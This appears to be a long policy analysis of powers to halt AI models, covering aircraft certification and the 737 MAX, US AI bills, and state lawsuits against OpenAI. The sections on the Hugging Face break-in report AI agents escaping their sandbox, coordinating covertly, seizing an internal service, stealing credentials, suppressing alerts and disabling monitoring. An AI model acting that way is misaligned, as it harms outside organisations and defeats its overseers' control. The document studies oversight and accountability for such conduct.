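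The Commission answers that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. It closed another case against Meta in the same month after the company promised changes. That approach could work when a model's developer is willing to add safeguards, but it offers little protection when the developer refuses, because leading companies now release new models within months and the Commission might finish its case after the model is obsolete.

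The urgency rule could shorten the process, since the Commission can demand a withdrawal before hearing the company's case. But the Commission would need convincing evidence within days of the release, and it may not receive the company's Model Report until the model is released.

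## Government approval before release: aircraft certification and the US federal bills

The European Commission would have to build its case while people were already using the model. If a company must instead wait for approval, a slow investigation delays sales, and the public is not exposed to the model in the meantime. The United States has regulated airliners this way for decades. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government similar power over AI models, although only some would require approval before release.

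### How aircraft certification works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new American airliner before it enters service. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design, and agrees with the FAA on the tests and analyses that will show whether the design meets safety regulations. It then runs the tests and submits the results, and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. The agency issues the certificate only if it finds that the design complies. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

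The maker has to prove that the aircraft is safe, so it stays on the ground until the review is finished. After approval, the FAA can order airlines to inspect or repair an aircraft, and it can ground a whole fleet. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the agency grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It later refused to let Boeing increase production of the MAX until the company improved its quality control.

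### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve work on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, while the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing's employees also approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two fatal crashes.

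The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In the original design it acted only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

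The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they thought it would operate only in rare conditions. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA required it.

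In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and concluded that the result would have been catastrophic. Some of the employees Boeing had appointed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but a House committee that investigated the MAX found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the appointed employees who responded reported undue pressure.

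The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and 189 people died. Two months later, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and did not let American airlines fly it again for 20 months.

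In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the 737 MAX crisis at more than $18 billion. A year later it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, with about $1.77 billion going to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $244 million to the government as a criminal penalty. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud.

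The first crash supports the view that a halt right weakens when its holder depends on the company for information and staff. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX, but the people who might have objected did not know how MCAS had changed. The second crash fits that explanation less well, because by then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and still chose not to ground the fleet. A regulator therefore needs to be willing to use its power, as well as having its own information and staff.

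The FAA had delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for decades, during which aviation had a very good safety record, and Congress kept delegation when it reformed certification in December 2020. The reform requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gives the FAA a say over which employees act for it, and prohibits managers from interfering with those employees' work.

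### Three bills introduced in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. These are the terms of three that members have introduced.

| | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | Department of Energy | Independent auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Nobody before release |
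| Who sees the results | The company and the department, with a summary for Congress | Department of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Homeland Security receives incident reports |
| Who can stop a model | Nobody, if the company takes part in testing | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Department of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
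| Status | In a Senate committee since September 2025 | In House committees since July 2026, with a revision under way | In a House committee since July 2026 |

#### Testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in classified tests and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. No one could release such a model without taking part.

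However, the bill sets no standard that a model must meet. If the department found that a model readily helped with attacks on power grids, the company would receive a report of the risks but could still release the model. The programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later rules, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements.

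The Senate had sent the bill to committee but taken no further action, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). The scheme may survive in other legislation, since a broader draft AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has a section with the same headings.

#### Emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. This power would apply to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, whereas the European Union's power to withdraw a model covers only its availability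 to others.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does. Read literally, the definition would allow an order against a model that carries such a risk today, even if any disaster were years away. A company would probably argue that "imminent" must mean more than that.

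Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. Illinois's auditors check whether a company followed its own framework, but these verifiers would also judge whether the framework was good enough. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model could pass despite a considerable risk.

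A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company ignored. That gives the verifier a strong reason to report faults, even if it might lose a client.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that are more protective.

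#### A shutdown power with gaps

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the technical means to slow or shut down their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in.

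The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and that covered systems are those a company offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a newly released system might escape the rules during its first months.

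The largest penalty in the three bills is $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, about 18% of OpenAI's daily revenue in August 2026. A company could still profit from defying the order unless a court enforced it. The minimum fine under the AI Risk Evaluation Act is less than 1% of that revenue, but the bill sets no maximum.

### Stronger proposals since September

Two bills from late 2026 come closer to the FAA's power over aircraft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a government licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal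 safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The SAFE draft deals more directly than the others with the weakness that the 737 MAX exposed, because officials would see the company's work for themselves. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Most of the draft would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt models would begin almost immediately.

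Anthropic has lobbied for a narrower power to halt models. Its draft bill would give evaluators 72 hours to report to the Department of Commerce any imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

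The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has a particular reason to want that limit. CNA also reports that in June 2026 the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If officials acted because they feared a catastrophe, this was a rare case of a government suspending a model for that reason. The executive branch has also begun to set terms for the industry without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and they regard the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

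Other proposals are less developed. Senate negotiators discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a package. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell then proposed audits before release.

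Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the furthest-reaching framework, though she has not introduced it as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's permission to operate, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

#### The votes

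Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes are probably attainable but a presidential veto would be much harder to overcome. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even a united Democratic Party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects broader support for modest measures, including mandatory incident reports and kill switches, than for strict limits on development.

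### A mandatory test that cannot stop a release

OpenAI published its own plan for federal legislation on 2 June 2026. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Department of Commerce, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards for a model but could not block its release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

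In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) argues that this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to advice. A company that ignored a warning would risk bad publicity and, if severe harm followed, liability. Khan considers this approach workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, which neither disclosure nor damages can undo.

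The deadline matters most when CAISI is busy. Suppose the law gives it 60 days, each evaluation takes 45, and it has enough staff for two at once. If five companies submit models on the same day, CAISI can finish only two of the evaluations by the deadline.

| Model | Evaluation would finish | Status on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | Day 45 | Fully tested |
| Third and fourth | Day 90 | 15 days of testing done |
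| Fifth | Day 135 | Not started |

Three of the five companies could release models that CAISI had not finished testing. A company that expected a poor result would also have a reason to submit its model when several others were in the queue. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In this example, 30 extra days would let CAISI finish two more models, but the fifth would need 75.

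Automatic permission has a precedent in US merger law, where companies can usually complete a deal if the government takes no action during a waiting period. The government can still sue later to break up the merged company, but it would have no comparable remedy once a company had published a model's weights.

More money would reduce the backlog, but the main cost is likely to be expert staff. Khan notes that a related House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, which has to compete with AI companies' salaries. CAISI would probably need to hire former employees of those companies, and OpenAI's plan has no rules on conflicts of interest.

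CAISI would also develop its tests with the industry and rely on some of the companies' own measurements. Khan therefore warns that companies could shape what counts as dangerous even if CAISI formally wrote the standards. She suggests that the government conduct the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. The FAA oversees far more companies and products.

Khan recognises that OpenAI's plan avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its customers. The plan also goes further than the voluntary testing in the White House's executive order of the same week. Requiring companies to publish CAISI's findings could be useful even without a veto, since customers would learn if a company had released a model against the government's advice.

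### Would prior approval work for AI?

Tests for some of the worst dangers are still immature. Khan points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. A regulator using poor tests could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

Supporters can answer that an aircraft maker, not the FAA, must supply the evidence of safety. But if a company had to prove the absence of a risk that nobody can measure, it could never release anything. A more practical law would base approval on dangers that evaluators can test for reasonably well, such as hacking ability, and keep emergency orders for the rest.

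Speed is another difficulty. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in January 2012 and received it more than five years later, while AI companies now release new models within months. Evaluators could save time by starting during training, as the SAFE draft would allow embedded staff to do. Without enough evaluators, however, the government would still have to choose between long delays and superficial reviews.

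Models also change much more often than aircraft. The AI Monitor notes that engineers assess aircraft against fairly stable designs. It considers aviation-style certification of every AI system impractical and recommends thresholds that trigger special review. The FRONTIER Act would have regulators define which changes to a model are substantial, and OpenAI proposes thresholds for testing new versions.

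The MAX shows the risk in that approach. The FAA approved it as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the dangerous expansion of MCAS was a late change to one part of the design. A rule for AI would need to cover small technical changes that greatly increase what a model can do, such as giving it new tools.

President Trump has resisted measures that might hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. A licensing law could apply equally to foreign models sold in the United States, but it could not slow their development abroad. That is a serious drawback if a few months' lead brings a lasting military advantage.

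Slowing American AI development helps rivals less if they can copy American models. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that China is stealing model weights, in which case faster American development would help China too. A law could require companies to improve security before they train further models. Stuart Russell, quoted by WPXI, compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. On that view, a country gains little by being first to build a system it cannot control.

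Boeing's experience also weakens the assumption that moving faster preserves a lead. It developed the MAX under pressure from a new Airbus model. The MAX was grounded for most of 2019, and Boeing delivered 380 aircraft that year while Airbus delivered 863.

Officials could also abuse the power to halt models. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it forced the company to suspend its models. That sequence explains why a company might want a judge involved, though it does not prove retaliation. But a hearing takes time, and the FAA could not have grounded the MAX 9 within a day if it had needed to win a court case first. A law could let the government act immediately but require it to justify the order to a judge within days.

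## State lawsuits against OpenAI: what follows when a company proceeds

A state without a licensing law usually has to sue to make an AI company stop a dangerous practice. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test that led to the break-in, and much of the state's case depends on why they let it continue.

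### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI began a training run for an experimental model on 7 May, according to a timeline that Willison (2026), a software developer, compiled from the company's talk at a security conference. It started several such runs in May and June, none for models it meant to release. OpenAI says it trains and tests agents in sandboxes, environments that limit what their code can affect, and usually keeps the agents apart from one another. But the agents began leaving messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software.

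In late May, a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responding staff traced to agents using their improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

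By 4 July the agents had gained lasting control over part of the internal service, and the service failed. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the compromised credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed evaluations on 7 July, CyberScoop reports. The agents then found another way out. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model took part, and the experimental model carried out most of the attack.

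OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. When it later investigated, it found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had obtained, and it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because someone had used them in the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

### Who could have stopped the test

The on-call staff were in the best position to stop the test on 27 June. They knew that agents were moving through the network in a way nobody had intended, and OpenAI would have lost little more than time by stopping. But on-call staff are usually there to keep systems running, and these staff had to decide during an incident. OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to such an alarm.

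The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had compromised a service on its own network, and it had had three days to decide what to do. It repaired the fault the agents had used, but they could look for another. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so repairing the sandbox would not have removed their tendency to attack it. Public accounts do not identify who approved the restart.

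Nobody outside the company could have intervened, because they didn't know about the earlier escapes. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review after the attack. It remains unclear whether the committee had heard about the escapes.

OpenAI has acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. It commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore starts on the day of the restart. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report for information about the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June.

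### California's unfair-competition claim

California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Seven weeks later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

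The first of the state's two claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state has to prove only one of these three kinds. The legislature intentionally wrote the law in broad language, according to the *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*.

- **Fraudulent.** The state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money.
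- **Unlawful.** The state can use a breach of almost any other law, such as one against hacking.
- **Unfair.** Courts have used several tests. One weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness, and another asks whether the practice offends a policy that the legislature has already adopted.

California alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. Treating this as unlawful hacking is difficult because California's computer-crime law generally applies to someone who knowingly gains access, and no employee is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The state could answer that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping and kept running them. That argument would depend heavily on evidence of what the staff understood on 27 June and 7 July.

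The fraud theory avoids this problem, since it concerns what OpenAI told people about its tests and not what the agents did.

### A public nuisance

A public nuisance is an interference with the health, property or comfort of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Typical examples are a factory that pollutes a river and a building that blocks a road. Under California law, the interference must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a court orders the defendant to end the nuisance or pay for ending it.

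States have tried to extend this doctrine to modern products, with mixed results. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer, and warned against turning the doctrine into a general law of product liability. That decision does not bind California's courts.

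OpenAI's situation is closer to the polluting factory's than to that of the paint and opioid makers. Those companies sold legal products that other people used, while OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked. But the state still has to show harm to the public. A break-in at one company is a private injury, however serious, so California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. It also cites attacks on software repositories, websites and foreign government databases. A judge may accept such a danger, but will want evidence that further attacks are likely, not just possible.

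The other dispute will probably be over the social value of the tests. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer has to test it without the safeguards that would make it refuse, or the result will understate the danger. The state objects that OpenAI deliberately removes these safeguards during experiments. That objection is weak on its own, because European law requires adversarial testing and safety researchers generally want more of it.

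California has a better argument about the extra risk that OpenAI took by testing carelessly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state weighs the potential harm against the social value of *unsafe* testing. On that comparison, the only benefit of leaving the sandbox open to escape is the time and money OpenAI saved. If OpenAI could have obtained the same results in a safer environment by pausing for two weeks in late June, the test's scientific value does not justify refusing to pause.

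### OpenAI's own words as evidence

California uses OpenAI's safety statements in two ways. OpenAI has warned for nearly a decade that AI could power cyberattacks, and the state treats this as proof that the company understood the danger. OpenAI also assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls those assurances misleading and alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies.

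Both sides can use the alert of 27 June. OpenAI can point out that its monitoring worked, since a tool detected the agents and staff correctly traced what they were doing. The state can reply that customers who heard about close oversight would have expected somebody to act on the alert.

Some of the state's evidence comes from what OpenAI has disclosed since the attack. In October the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta cites both, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI also told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's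 public statement called them "80 known incidents".

A company's lawyers could conclude from this that candour increases legal risk. California's rules of evidence offer some protection, because a plaintiff generally cannot use a later repair to prove fault. That rule more clearly covers strengthening a sandbox than publishing an account of why the old one failed.

But withholding information from investigators can also create legal risk. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". If OpenAI had disclosed more to investigators, the state would have had more evidence about the incidents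 but a weaker claim that the company could not be trusted to report them.

### Penalties and profits

California wants injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct.

The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). At its August 2026 rate of revenue, OpenAI took in that much in a little over five minutes.

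The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them. If one million Californian customers received an assurance about secure testing that the court found deceptive, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. Courts have wide discretion and rarely go that far, but counting this way has led to large penalties. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual misleading communications. The judge must also consider how serious, persistent and deliberate the misconduct was, and the defendant's net worth.

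The state's best chance of winning a large fine is to focus on OpenAI's statements to customers. The break-in involved hundreds of agents and a serious danger, but it would count as only a few violations under most counting methods.

Making a company surrender its profits is meant to prevent it from gaining by breaking the law, whatever the fine. A state law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general seek this remedy in unfair-competition cases. The remedy would be difficult to apply to a test, because the experimental model was not on sale and earned nothing directly. The state might instead try to show that OpenAI got its products to market sooner by testing carelessly, or that customers paid for subscriptions because they believed its assurances. Either way, it would have to estimate how much of the revenue came from the misconduct.

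### Why SB 53 and the memorandum are not separate claims

California sued OpenAI under older, more general laws. It made no separate claim under SB 53, which requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, or under the 2025 memorandum, which protects the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release.

For SB 53, the most likely explanation is that the older laws fit the facts better and offer more useful remedies. SB 53 is about risks of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-in caused nothing on that scale. The state would also have to identify a specific promise in the framework that OpenAI broke, which is hard when the promises are vague and the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 has a higher maximum fine per violation, at $1 million, but the Unfair Competition Law expressly lets a judge order a company to stop.

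California can still rely on SB 53. A breach of that law could count as an "unlawful" practice under the claim the state has already made, and the allegation about internal policies would fit that argument. If documents from the lawsuit showed a clear breach of the framework, the state could ask to add a separate claim.

The memorandum fits less well, because the agents attacked during an internal test and the company is not known to have overruled the committee.

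The memorandum's requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission on safety issues might still apply. When Bonta accepted the restructuring, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) announced concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A year later, he alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth first. To show that this breached the memorandum, he would have to prove what the directors themselves considered. The general laws let him sue over the company's conduct without proving the directors' motives.

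### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for detecting agents that depart from its instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

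The first point is true, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems, but it is a limited defence in court. Although common practice can affect what counts as reasonable, a judge can still find that a whole industry was careless.

The second point could help OpenAI more. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so California courts generally refuse one when the misconduct has ended and is unlikely to recur. OpenAI will probably argue that it has fixed the faults that led to the July attack. California replies that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since then, but some of those happened before July. For example, agents entered Australian government websites in June, but the public learned of it only in September. To get an injunction, the state needs to concentrate on failures that occurred after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, such as the agents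 that could disable monitoring.

No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reported on the suit.

### Florida's suit and the other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, over ChatGPT's effects on users. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored experts' warnings, and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence while assuring users that it was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, strict liability (responsibility for a defective product even without carelessness), fraud and public nuisance.

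| | Florida | California | Four nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of suit | June 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI companies and Altman | OpenAI's foundation and its company | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main concern | ChatGPT's effects on users | Unsafe training and testing | Cyberattacks and other losses of control |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10,000 | $2,500 for each defendant | None sought |
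| Seeks an injunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Florida also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. A chief executive who can treat a corporate fine as an expense may take more notice of a judgment against his own property. To win, the state will normally have to show that Altman took part in or directed the wrongdoing, since his position alone would not be enough.

In September Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from launching new products that lack safety standards approved by a third party. This is the closest any of the state cases comes to requiring prior approval. None of the state AI laws requires a company to get outside approval of its safety standards before a launch.

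The request goes well beyond the conduct in the June complaint. Florida's evidence concerns ChatGPT, while an order on "new products" could also cover a coding tool or a model for chemists. Judges normally tailor an injunction to the wrong the plaintiff has shown. The court would also have to decide who could serve as the third party and what the standards should contain, and auditors of frontier AI still disagree about both. OpenAI might also object that banning a text-producing product in advance restricts speech. A narrower order would be easier to defend, such as one requiring outside approval of protections for minors before OpenAI launches a new version of ChatGPT.

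Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, also over ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. British Columbia has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the perpetrator of a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

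In these cases, states can gather much of their evidence from users and their saved conversations, while California needs records of experiments that only OpenAI holds. But California could more easily describe what it would want stopped, because a judge can forbid a type of test more precisely than a chatbot's tendency to flatter vulnerable people.

States had also tried to get information without suing. On 3 August, 15 of them sent a letter demanding that OpenAI explain the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Such a letter can pressure a company to answer but, unlike a subpoena, does not legally oblige it to.

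#### A suit against the whole industry

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued five AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits' suit partly answers OpenAI's objection to being singled out, and an order against all five companies would reduce the competitive disadvantage of obeying it.

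Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs under this law since 2004. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by diverting its own resources to counter the practice. Each group will have to show what it spent and why before a judge considers whether the companies tested their models safely.

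### How a court-ordered halt would work

Filing a complaint does not by itself stop the company from proceeding. A plaintiff who cannot wait for a trial has to ask for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, both of which are temporary. A judge can issue a permanent injunction at the end of the case.

| Order | When a judge can grant it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Within days, in an emergency | Usually a few weeks at most |
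| Preliminary injunction | After written evidence and a hearing | Until the end of the case |
| Permanent injunction | After trial or a settlement | As long as the court provides |

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. If the attorney general sues under a law that expressly provides for injunctions, such as the Unfair Competition Law, and shows that he will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the harm to each side.

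OpenAI could cite its voluntary pause in September, which it has said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The state could cite the same pause to show that OpenAI can stop for weeks without collapsing. A ban on one kind of test would be much easier to justify than a ban on all training.

In Florida, a plaintiff seeking an injunction normally has to show that it has a substantial likelihood of winning, that there is a threat of irreparable harm, that damages would be an inadequate remedy, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. Florida would have to meet this test for unreleased products, whose harms it can only predict.

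The order must also be clear enough that the company knows what it may do. An order to "test your models safely" would be too vague. A judge could instead forbid OpenAI to run tests of hacking ability in any internet-connected environment until an independent expert had confirmed that agents could not escape. The expert would in effect hold a halt right over those tests.

The wording of a court order affects whether it stays in force during an appeal. In California, an order that forbids conduct generally does, but an appeal usually suspends an order that requires the company to do something new. A ban on certain tests could therefore take effect at once, while an order to build a better sandbox might not take effect until the appeal is decided. A state that wants quick results has a reason to ask for the ban and let the company choose how to make the tests safe.

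#### What makes the company obey

An injunction is a consent rule in Calabresi and Melamed's terms, so its strength depends on the penalty for violating it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is up to $6,000 per violation, an amount OpenAI takes in as revenue in under five seconds. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation.

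A judge can also punish contempt of court. The fines are small, but the judge can jail individuals who knowingly disobey an order, and can hold someone who refuses to carry one out until he complies. Because executives can't pass jail time on to shareholders, the threat of contempt keeps a rich defendant from simply paying $6,000 a day to continue.

### Why a court acts late

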